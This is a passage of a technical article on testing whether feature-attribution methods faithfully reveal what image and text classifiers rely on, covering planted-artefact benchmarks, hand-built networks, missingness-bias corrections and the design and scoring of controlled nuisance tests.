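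Without such a bucket test, designed data can mislead. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which each class had its own background. The benchmark was based on the view that a correct attribution must highlight the background. But a network trained on these images reached high accuracy with either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could say in advance which it would use.

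### Changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original features useless. For example, given unstamped X-rays labelled "cancer" or "healthy", we would keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then stamp exactly the images whose new label is "cancer".

A network that ignores the stamp can do no better than recognise the original label perfectly. If it then answers with that label, it is right with probability $r$, and if it always answers with the opposite, it is right with probability $1 - r$. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

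$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

and any network that does better must use the stamp. With $r = 0.5$ the limit is 50%. Luck could carry a network over the limit on a small test set, but the chance of reaching 95% on 200 images by guessing is less than one in $10^{43}$. The margin matters, though. With $r = 0.8$, a network that ignores the stamp could still reach 85% on 200 images about one time in 20.

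The argument shows that the network uses the corner where the stamp may appear, but not that it uses the stamp itself. The network could learn to recognise healthy patients by an empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count any attribution to that corner as correct, whether or not the image has a stamp.

In their main experiment they trained 100 image classifiers (ResNet-34) from scratch on photographs of similar bird species, with $r = 0.5$. The planted feature was a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue or pixel noise. About 70 of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy, and for those, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. They tested five attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. None achieved this consistently.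 SHAP did best, with an average of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, but a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Only SHAP on watermarks improved steadily as the mark became more visible, which is of little help to an engineer looking for marks she has overlooked.

Expecting 100% of the attribution to fall on the altered region is too strict for some of these features. To tell whether someone has brightened a region, a network may compare it with the rest of the photograph. The rest then acts as a suppressor, like the sensor's reference channel, because it helps to cancel differences in exposure. The accuracy limit proves that the network uses the altered region, but the network may also use the rest of the photograph. This objection is much weaker for watermarks.

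When $r$ is above 0.5, the original features become useful again, and the reference for the planted feature's share of the credit becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley formula to split the accuracy of a nearly perfect network between the two groups of features, which gives the planted feature at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or at least 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attributions were consistent with this for watermarks but not for the other planted features. The comparison is loose because the formula splits accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map splits the output for one image.

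They also ran a test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks trained on these reviews predicted the labels with over 97% accuracy. People often read a network's attention weights, which determine how much each word adds to its summary of the text, as attributions. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention, although they made up 7.9% of the words and were the only words that indicated the label. In a second version, only the articles in the second half of each review followed the label. These received 12.0% of the attention, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%. Models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone did much better. They found nearly all the articles in the first version,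 but in the second they sometimes also selected the uninformative ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before applying it to a real network. An engineer first trains networks that have to use a known feature, then checks that the method finds that feature. These test networks are trained on random labels, so nobody would deploy them, and she cannot apply the procedure to a network she has already trained.

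### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that training never guarantees that a network uses everything its designers intended. They trained a network on two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge, and the other showed a circle in the centre and another near the lower right. The network classified both images correctly. When they cut the images apart, it still classified both edge objects correctly, but only one of the two central objects, the result expected from guessing. They conclude that the network ignored the centre completely.

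The experiment shows that a network can reach 100% accuracy without needing half of the designed features. But two test images are too few to show that the network gave the centre no weight. The images with empty edges were new to it, and it could have failed on one of them even if it gave the centre some weight.

Zhang and colleagues therefore skip training and choose every weight themselves. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. Its building block uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to check whether a whole number $x$ exceeds $i$:

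$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

This gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The difference $I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)$ is then 1 only if $x$ is exactly $N$; passed through another ReLU, it forms a detector $I_N$ for that number. Three such detectors recognise a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$:

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

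For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, while a pixel of (255, 127, 1) gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Convolutional layers then add up the ones, so the network outputs the number of pixels of each colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small trained image classifier. Every coloured pixel counts equally, and the background does not count. Pixels of a rival colour lower the probability of the winning colour, so the reference includes the sign of each pixel's contribution.

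To compare a map with this reference, Zhang and colleagues use soft versions of precision and recall, which accept graded scores. With $a_j$ for the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ for its reference value,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Suppose four pixels have reference values of (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores of (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0). Precision is 1.2/1.4 = 0.86, because little of the score falls on the wrong pixels. Recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6, because one relevant pixel scores only 0.2. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two is at least 0.5. A method that fails on this network is not faithful for all networks of this kind, but one that passes could still be unfaithful for others.

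DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. It passed only when the experimenters ignored the signs. LIME's result depended on the software that first divides the image into segments. It failed with one program and passed with two others.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). Part of that success is automatic, because integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so its precision must be perfect with the true background colour. The precision test is therefore informative only when the baseline is wrong, and nobody knows the true baseline for real photographs.

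The hand-made detectors also differ from trained ones in responding to only a single shade of a colour. A trained network that responds to one shade of orange will usually respond to neighbouring shades as well. Methods that depend on gradients may therefore do worse here than on an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones and that they did not study transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

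### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that builds transformers whose computations are known in advance. The experimenter writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and works out the values each operation can produce. It converts operations on single positions into feed-forward layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers, gives each variable its own space in the vector that the layers share, and writes out the weights.

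One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network compiled from this program has a shared vector of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the fraction. Two of the network's four layers do nothing. An experimenter therefore knows which tokens affect the output and which parts of the network compute it.

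The experimenter still cannot state the importance of the "a" in "xacx" without saying what would replace it. Changing it to "c" leaves the final output at 1/2, changing it to "x" raises the output to 3/4, and deleting it gives 2/3. Erramilli (2026) makes a similar point about measurements inside a network in *Mechanistic Tomography*. Gradients, joint edits of several components, and patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another, may each measure a different quantity. In his test with Tracr, the interventions needed depended on the basis, the coordinates used to describe the network's internal state.

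Lindner and colleagues suggest that future work could test gradient-based attribution, among other tools, on such networks. They concede that the networks may not be realistic, since trained transformers do not keep a separate space for every variable. To make them more realistic, they trained a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and let less important ones overlap. But because the projection is trained, the experimenter has to check again that the network still follows the program.

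### Editing the input

None of these procedures tells an engineer what her own trained network relies on. For that she has to intervene on its input. If she suspects a particular artefact, she can add it to clean inputs and count how often the prediction changes. The reliance score is the share of inputs whose predicted class switches to the artefact's class:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i \oplus a) = c\big]$$

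Here $c$ is the class that the artefact accompanied in training, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are inputs that the network assigns to some other class. The term $x_i \oplus a$ is $x_i$ with the artefact added, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. If a network classifies 200 unstamped X-rays as healthy, and adding the stamp changes 150 of those predictions to cancer, the reliance score is 0.75.

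The score misses changes that do not cross the decision threshold. A stamp that raises the predicted probability of cancer from 5% to 45% on every image has a reliance score of zero, so the change in probability is worth recording too. Some predictions may also switch because any new object in the corner disturbs the network. Repeating the test with a neutral mark of the same size that never appeared in training shows how many predictions switch for this reason.

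Removing one artefact at a time can also miss features the network uses. Suppose a network answers "cancer" if it detects either the stamp or a hospital tag, and an image has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, even though the network relies on nothing else. Zhou and colleagues criticise tests that delete features one at a time for this reason. The experimenter has to remove both together, but an image with 100 regions has 4,950 pairs to try. According to Erramilli, suitably designed measurements can recover such pair interactions, which maps of single effects miss.

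An experimenter who plants an artefact in an image can remove it exactly, because she has the original. If a stamp was already there when the hospital saved the image, she has to replace it with something else, and the network may react to the replacement.

### When the network reacts to the gap

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this problem for images. Black patches used to remove pixels can themselves affect the model's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans. A network correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but classified the scan as healthy when they blacked out parts unrelated to the tumour, even though the tumour was still visible.

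Following Jain and colleagues, they measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking random parts of the input:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k p'_k \ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of predictions for class $k$ on the original inputs and $p'_k$ the share on the masked ones. If a network calls half of the original scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Since the measure compares only totals, it would be zero for a network that switched equally often in both directions, however erratic its individual answers were.

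The bias can distort a reference value as well as an attribution. If any large black patch pushes the network towards "healthy", an experimenter who blacks out harmless tissue will wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. Occlusion uses the same black patches, so its map will show the same error and match the reference. This agreement is weak evidence that either is correct, just as it would be for two models that learned from the same drifting sensor.

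Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect in their hand-made network by adding channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and disturb the count. They then ranked attribution methods in two ways, by agreement with the known reference and by common tests that insert or delete pixels. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
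|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add pixels in order of their score | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove pixels in order of their score | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random sets of pixels and compare the change with their total score | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the disturbance present, the insertion test gave almost no information about which methods were faithful. Even without the disturbance, two of the three tests agreed only moderately with the reference.

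### Correcting for missingness

One remedy is to use a network that can process incomplete inputs. Jain and colleagues showed that transformers allow a more natural form of removal than blacking out pixels, and that this made debugging more reliable. But handling missing values directly does not always help. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, can do this, but Sridhar and colleagues found that it made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

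Their own correction, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its outputs. It takes the vector $z$ of raw class scores and replaces it with

$$R_\theta(z) = Wz + b$$

MCal fits a matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the complete input. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum the software finds is the best possible one. The MCal paper recommends a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing. It tests MCal on medical images with a vision transformer, on medical questions with a language model (Llama-3.1-8B), and on tables with XGBoost. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the network on masked inputs did.

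This fit is questionable as a way to measure reliance. When the mask covers the tumour itself, the model should become less certain, but the fit still rewards the answer "tumour". The correction doesn't take into account which parts of a particular scan are missing, so it shifts the outputs by the same rule for every scan at a given level of masking. This limits the error, but the shift may still cancel some of the real effect of removing evidence.

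*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) corrects the network's confidence instead. When a network is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, but networks are usually no longer calibrated on masked inputs. The paper's method, ReCalX, divides the raw class scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and uses a different temperature for each level of masking.

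A vision transformer's largest calibration error was 0.262 on the ImageNet photographs when zeros replaced the missing pixels. Ordinary temperature scaling, which chooses one temperature using only complete images, raised this error to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008. The results varied more on tabular data, where ReCalX reduced the largest error by between 7% and 92%.

Decker and colleagues also derived how poor calibration affects the global importance of a set of features $S$. They define this importance, $v(S)$, as how much the network's average loss falls when it receives the features in $S$ rather than none:

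$$v(S) = D_{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S;\, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the network's output is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$ when every feature is masked. The second is the information that the network's output $f_S$ carries about the label $Y$ when only the features in $S$ are visible. The third is the calibration error of $f_S$, which lowers the apparent importance of the features. With perfect calibration, only the second term remains.

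But that term measures how much information the outputs carry about the label, not how strongly the network reacts to a feature. A network might react strongly to a stamp that is unrelated to the disease in the test data, yet with perfect calibration the stamp by itself would have an importance of zero. For global scores, the correction therefore shifts the measurement away from the network's reliance on a feature and towards the feature's association with the label.

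A second theorem limits how far the attributions for a single input can be from those of a perfectly calibrated network. With probability $1 - \delta$, the mean squared difference is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 4.9. The bound is then uninformative for Shapley values of a probability, because they lie between −1 and 1 and their mean squared difference cannot exceed 4.

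The experiments are better evidence. On a table of electricity data, removing the three features that ranked highest after ReCalX and then retraining the network raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a retrained network may replace a lost feature with another that works equally well, so the loss does not show what the old network relied on. Explanations also changed less after ReCalX when the experimenters altered the input slightly, though stable explanations can be consistently wrong.

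ReCalX and MCal cannot replace each other. ReCalX divides all scores by the same positive number, so the same class still scores highest and the prediction never changes. It therefore cannot correct the brain scan's false "healthy" to "tumour", and it changes neither the missingness bias, as defined above, nor the reliance score. MCal can change the predicted class, but then the attributions describe the corrected network rather than the original one.

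### What counts as absent

Even if the network behaves perfectly, the experimenter has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. For Shapley values, the experimenter can replace absent features with values chosen without regard to the features still present, or with values consistent with them. Sarpong and Commey list a single fixed value as a third option.

Suppose half of the training X-rays come from the cancer centre and have both a stamp and a black border, while the rest have neither. A network outputs 1 if it detects the stamp and 0 otherwise, and ignores the border. For a stamped image, the scores must add up to 0.5, the difference between the network's output of 1 and its average output of 0.5. If the method fills gaps with values from any image, the expected output given only the border is still 0.5, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for the stamp and 0 for the border. If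 it uses only values that fit the visible part of the image, the border implies the stamp, so the expected output given only the border is 1, and the stamp and the border get 0.25 each.

Adding or painting out the border never changes the prediction, so its reliance score is zero. Measured against that zero, the score of 0.25 is a false alarm. Yet it correctly shows that, in realistic data, the border predicts the network's output as well as the stamp does. Zhou and colleagues hold that a method explains a network badly if it highlights features the network ignores, however the method defines attribution. That is a sensible demand for an engineer who wants to know what the network relies on, but it rules out, before any experiment, methods that replace removed features with values that fit the remaining ones.

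Other methods, such as the gradient and LRP, do not remove features. Blacking out the stamp gives a fair reference value for occlusion with black patches, but the gradient can disagree with that value because it correctly measures something else. An experimenter who compares methods therefore needs a separate reference value for each definition of absence, computed with the same fill-in values as the method. For occlusion of a single region, the reference and the attribution are the same calculation, so the method cannot fail the test.

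## How is a controlled nuisance test built and scored?

A controlled nuisance test compares attributions from models that rely on a nuisance, such as a hospital stamp, with attributions from models that don't. Both kinds of model are tested on inputs with and without the nuisance. The models that don't rely on the stamp show how high its attribution score can be even when a network ignores it. The same steps apply to a false peak in a spectrum or an offset in a sensor channel.

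### Choosing the nuisance and predicting the scores

The experimenter first chooses a nuisance, such as a stamp, that she can add and remove exactly, and states whether it should matter. If she is testing faithfulness, the stamp should receive a high attribution score in networks that rely on it and a score close to zero in the others.

She should also write down the results she would expect if the scores followed something else. *Feature salience* did this for four possible causes of a high score in its watermark test.

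| Cause of a high score | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | High in networks for which the mark went with the label, and lower in the others |
| Suppression | Higher in networks that saw the mark equally often in both classes than in networks that never saw it |
| Novelty | High only when a network that never saw the mark in training meets it in a test |
| Visual salience | High wherever the mark is visible, however the network was trained |

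A mark in a fixed place complicates the first prediction. The network can also use the mark's absence as evidence, so a faithful map may score an empty corner as highly as a stamped one. Placing the mark at random positions reduces this problem because it spreads the evidence of absence over the whole image.

### Training the models

The experimenter makes three versions of the training set from the same images. In the first, the mark is correlated with the label. *Feature salience* put its watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, the mark is independent of the label and appears on 50% of each class. The third has no marks. Networks trained on the second version are the best comparison for measuring reliance on the mark, because the mark is familiar to them but doesn't predict the class. Networks trained without marks show how the scores respond to a mark the network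 hasn't seen before.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, obtained a similar contrast from a single set of images. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another, on the same images, to name the scene. Their "model contrast score" is the difference between the two networks in average attribution to the object. However, the networks differ so much in how heavily they rely on the object that an attribution method could detect this difference and still miss a weaker shortcut.

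Designed training data can also teach a network something unintended. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, tested an audit that uses an image generator to turn one clinical feature of a skin image up or down and records the classifier's response. They trained one control network to detect a blue-whitish veil, using the images with the highest and lowest veil scores. But hardly any images had a veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil score. They differed by 1.22 in blood vessel score. In the audit, the network responded more to vessels than to the veil. This counted as a failure of the audit, although the network may in fact have learned to rely more on vessels.

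Rahman and colleagues then built new controls for four other features, pairing images that differed in one feature and were similar in the remaining six. All 16 of these controls passed.

### Confirming reliance

Training on a confound makes reliance likely but not certain, so the experimenter measures every network's reliance score. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85. They counted it as non-reliant if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background).

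A network can have a low reliance score and still use the marked pixels. If it was trained on independent marks, it may learn to subtract the mark from the tissue beneath it. Adding the mark then leaves the output unchanged, as drift did in the two-channel sensor, but some attribution to the marked pixels would be faithful. Another reason to train networks without the mark is that they cannot have learned this correction.

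### Scoring the four combinations

Next, she computes attributions for the same test images with and without the mark. *Feature salience* scores each map by its relative importance, the average score of a marked pixel divided by that of any pixel in the image:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of pixels that the mark covers, or would cover in an unmarked image. A value of 1 means these pixels score no higher than average. The largest possible value is $d/|W|$, which is about 8.3 for a watermark that covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels.

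The following numbers are invented.

| | With the mark | Without the mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant networks | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Non-reliant networks | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An experimenter who tested only the reliant networks would report that the mark raised its area's relative importance by 1.4, and might conclude that the method detects shortcuts. But the mark raises it by 1.1 even in networks that don't rely on it. Only the remaining 0.3 is due to reliance:

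$$(2.4 - 1.0) - (2.1 - 1.0) = 0.3$$

Adebayo and colleagues instead compare whole maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1, and the researchers treat values above 0.75 as high similarity. Their detection measure compares a reliant network's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. Their "cause-for-concern" measure compares maps from reliant and non-reliant networks on unmarked images, which is all an engineer can do if she doesn't know about the mark. If these maps look alike, they give her no warning that a network relies on the mark.

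The false-alarm measure takes images that contain the mark and compares the attribution maps of a network that relies on the mark with those of a network that doesn't. High similarity suggests that the method would lead a user to be equally suspicious of both networks. But two maps can also be similar because both highlight the same bones, so a second version of the measure compares the non-reliant network's map with the ideal map of the mark.

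*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about whether a model relies on a spurious signal. A small, consistent difference like the 0.3 above could score well on this measure even if a person looking at one map would not notice it.

### Controls and repeats

Some of the controls should not depend on the network. *Feature salience* used the raw image as its own "attribution", along with a Laplace filter, which subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. The filter gives zero in flat areas and large values at edges. If it scores 2.0 with the mark and 1.0 without, then the mark's edges alone can produce a difference of 1.0, close to the 1.1 in the non-reliant networks. The filter gives the same map for every network, so its difference due to reliance is zero.

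Random scores are a weaker control than the edge filter. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes significance tests against random or naive explanations as common. But random scores give a relative importance of about 1 with or without the mark, so the edge filter would easily beat them, and an attribution method that beats them may be no better than the filter.

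Networks trained on shuffled labels serve as blanks, but one blank is not enough. Rahman and colleagues required such a network's response to stay below a quarter of their melanoma classifiers' typical response. The first one passed with a ratio of 0.023. But its outputs hardly varied from image to image, and when they divided each network's response by the spread of its own outputs, the ratio rose to 0.47. They trained 17 more, and 11 of the 18 would have met the original limit. They ended up using all 18 to estimate how large a response can arise in a network that has learned nothing about melanoma.

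The experimenter also has to repeat the training with different random seeds and data splits. Suppose she trains ten pairs of reliant and non-reliant networks, and the difference due to reliance averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 between pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so the method may not respond to reliance at all. With 40 pairs, the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.46.

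Testing on more images does not show whether a result would recur in newly trained networks. *Feature salience* trained 25 networks on each version of the data (five splits with five seeds each), but its significance tests averaged the five networks from one split and treated the 1,440 test images as the repeats. These tests therefore show only whether a difference would recur for new images.

### From scores to flags

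In practice an engineer uses a threshold and flags every network whose score is above it. How often her flags are right depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 10% of networks rely on an artefact, and a method flags 90% of these and 60% of the rest. Of 1,000 networks, 100 rely on the artefact and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 540 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 630 flags are right, or 14%:

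$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.14$$

A benchmark in which half the networks are reliant would give a more flattering 60% for the same method.

These rates fit the invented numbers above. If relative importance varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3 around averages of 2.4 for the reliant networks and 2.1 for the others, a threshold of 2.02 flags about 90% of the reliant networks and 60% of the others. Raising the threshold to 2.6 reduces these rates to 25% and 5%, but 63% of the flags are still wrong. No threshold works well because the two groups overlap too much.

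### Varying the strength

A test that uses the mark at only one strength can miss both a threshold and a ceiling in its effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reduces even continuous confounders to "present" or "absent", which makes images easy to group but discards information about the confounder's strength.

A dose-response test uses several strengths of either the stamp or the networks' reliance on it. In the first version, the experimenter makes the stamp gradually more opaque and plots the scores for reliant and non-reliant networks. If both curves rise in parallel, the scores follow the stamp's visibility. In the second version, she keeps the image fixed and changes how strongly the networks rely on the stamp. A faithful score should rise with reliance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective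 Agent* (2025) provides 130 object-recognition models for the second version, each with a parameter that sets the strength of a built-in reliance.

Yang and Kim tried to create ten levels of reliance on an artefact by varying the training data. They pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain the dog, the less it reveals about the scene. They measured reliance on images of bamboo forest, which always contained the dog in training, by removing the dog and recording the loss of accuracy. The loss was 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had the dog, and at most 2 points with seven or more. The training therefore produced closer to two levels of reliance than ten, so experimenters should plot attributions against measured reliance rather than the number of classes containing the dog.

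*Hide and Seek* (2026) trained models on images with a planted shortcut at four different rates, then correlated the size of each model's attributions to real image content with its accuracy on clean images. Both should fall as the model depends more on the shortcut. For the paper's own method, the correlation was 0.85 on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and 0.82 on the COCO-Stuff images. A high correlation shows that the attributions fall with accuracy, but not that they fall by the right amount.

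### Conveyance

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, apply a related test to uncertainty attributions, which score how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction. To compute these, they run a network many times while randomly switching off some of its units or connections, compute an ordinary attribution for each run, and take the variance of each feature's scores. They use "conveyance" to mean a method's ability to assign added uncertainty to the right features.

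To measure it, they shift one feature to four standard deviations above its average, far outside its usual range, and see whether it moves up the ranking of uncertain features. If $r$ is its rank before the shift and $r'$ its rank afterwards, the relative rank improvement is

$$\text{RRI} = \frac{r - r'}{r}$$

A move from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and a fall from first to fourth scores −3. On a table of wine measurements with 11 features, the average score was about 0.7 for integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP, −0.5 for SHAP and −2.0 for LIME.

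These averages are hard to interpret without reference values. Schiller and colleagues shift each of the 11 features in turn, so every starting rank occurs once per sample. The average would be 0.73 if the shifted feature always ranked first, −2.02 if it always ranked last, and about −0.65 if rankings were random. By comparison, the three gradient-based methods are almost perfect on this test, SHAP is close to random, and LIME nearly always ranks the shifted feature last.

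A near-perfect score still doesn't show that the methods found real uncertainty. On standardised data, moving a feature from 1 to 4 multiplies the variance of its gradient-times-input score by 16 if the variance of the gradients stays the same. The network's uncertainty may really have increased too, but the scores of other features can also cancel the added variance. The experimenter can check by shifting the feature in steps, from one standard deviation to four, and comparing its score with the variance of the network's output at each step. Schiller and colleagues used only the largest shift, so their test doesn't show how the scores change with the size of the shift.

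On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted the colours of small patches, and the average rank improvement was negative for every method. They could not tell whether the attributions or the measure was at fault. Their second measure of conveyance compares the attributions with a linear calculation like the GUM's law of propagation. It hardly correlated with the rank improvement on either dataset, so they concluded that the two measures capture different aspects of conveyance.

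### Why an additive spike is a weak test

Spike recovery suggests a simple experiment: add a known term $a x_j$ to a model's output and check whether the attribution finds it. For many methods the answer follows from the algebra. Let $g(x) = f(x) + a x_j$. The gradient of $g$ with respect to $x_j$ is that of $f$ plus the constant $a$, so integrated gradients gives

$$\phi_j(g) = \phi_j(f) + (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 a\,d\alpha = \phi_j(f) + a(x_j - x'_j)$$

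The other scores don't change. With a baseline of zero, the method recovers exactly $a x_j$. If $a = 0.5$ and $x_j = 4$, the score for $x_j$ rises by 2, regardless of the rest of the model.

The same happens with Shapley values that replace missing features with values from a fixed baseline, which Sarpong and Commey call the single-reference version. The output for a set of features gains $a x_j$ if the set contains feature $j$, and $a x'_j$ otherwise. The change in output from adding feature $j$ to any set therefore increases by $a(x_j - x'_j)$, and so does the weighted average of these changes. When any other feature is added, the extra term cancels out.

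A recovery of 100% in this experiment shows that the software works, which is worth checking once. It doesn't show that the method gives sensible scores for $f$. (The algebra applies to the raw class score. Converting it to a probability bends the relationship, so recovery is no longer automatic.)

A more useful test makes the nuisance interact with the signal, for example through an output that cannot exceed a maximum. Suppose a model adds a signal $s$ and a nuisance $m$ but levels off at 4:

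$$f(s, m) = \min(s + m,\, 4)$$

With $s = 3$ and $m = 2$, removing the nuisance lowers the output by 1, from 4 to 3. The methods now disagree when the baseline is zero.

| Method | Score for the signal | Score for the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 |

Gradient times input misses the nuisance completely because the output has levelled off. Occlusion matches the reference by construction. The Shapley value of 1.5 averages the nuisance's effect with the signal present (1) and without it (2), so it is correct by its own definition. If the signal rises to 4, removing the nuisance no longer changes the output, but the nuisance still has a Shapley value of 1. An engineer who reads that score as the effect of removing the nuisance will raise a false alarm.

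### What to fix in advance

An experimenter who can adjust the scoring after seeing the maps can usually find a version that favours her method. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: how the method represents absent features, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, how the method perturbs inputs, and its rule for passing relevance back through the network. Not every method involves all five. A test also needs fixed cut-offs for reliance, a threshold for flags, and a choice of class score to explain. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for the class that appeared with the artefact in training.

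The choice of baseline alone can create an apparent effect. Suppose a mark brightens pixels from 0.4 to 0.9 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and the gradient stays the same. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the scores of those pixels by 2.25. If the mark covers 5% of the image, its relative importance rises from 1.0 to 2.1, the value for the non-reliant networks in the invented example. With a white baseline, the scores would fall to a sixth of their original values. Running the test with both baselines shows how much of a result depends on this choice.

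The baseline must also match the one used for the reference values. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of hand-built models with known attributions, uses a baseline of zero unless otherwise stated.

The score also depends on whether attributions are summed with their signs or as absolute values. If one half of a stamp scores +3 and the other half −3, the signed total is 0 and the absolute total is 6. The signed total hides strong effects that oppose each other, while the absolute total includes noise that would otherwise cancel. *Feature salience* uses absolute values, which suits a search for anything the network might use but loses the direction of the effect.

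A percentage score needs a stated denominator. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents a classifier for medical images that produces its own explanations, and reports a "confounder sensitivity" of 0.747 for a planted tag. The paper defines this as the share of the top 10% of pixels that fall on the tag, but interprets it as the share of the tag's pixels that are in the top 10%. For a tag that covers 2% of the image, a perfect attribution map would score 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

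Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into their code before running the test that used it. For a later set of controls, they also printed the rule beforehand with a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone edits the text. That rule required at least 50 matched pairs of training images for each feature. One feature had only 37 pairs, so they counted it as not passed.

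## Do attributions reveal a background artefact that the model relies on?

Attributions sometimes reveal such an artefact. The best-known case is a copyright watermark on pictures of horses, which nobody had noticed until a heatmap highlighted it. Researchers have since run experiments with planted artefacts, in which heatmaps often highlighted a visible mark that the network relied on. The heatmaps were much less useful when the artefact was diffuse, such as blur, or when the person reading them did not know what to look for.

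### The watermark on the horses

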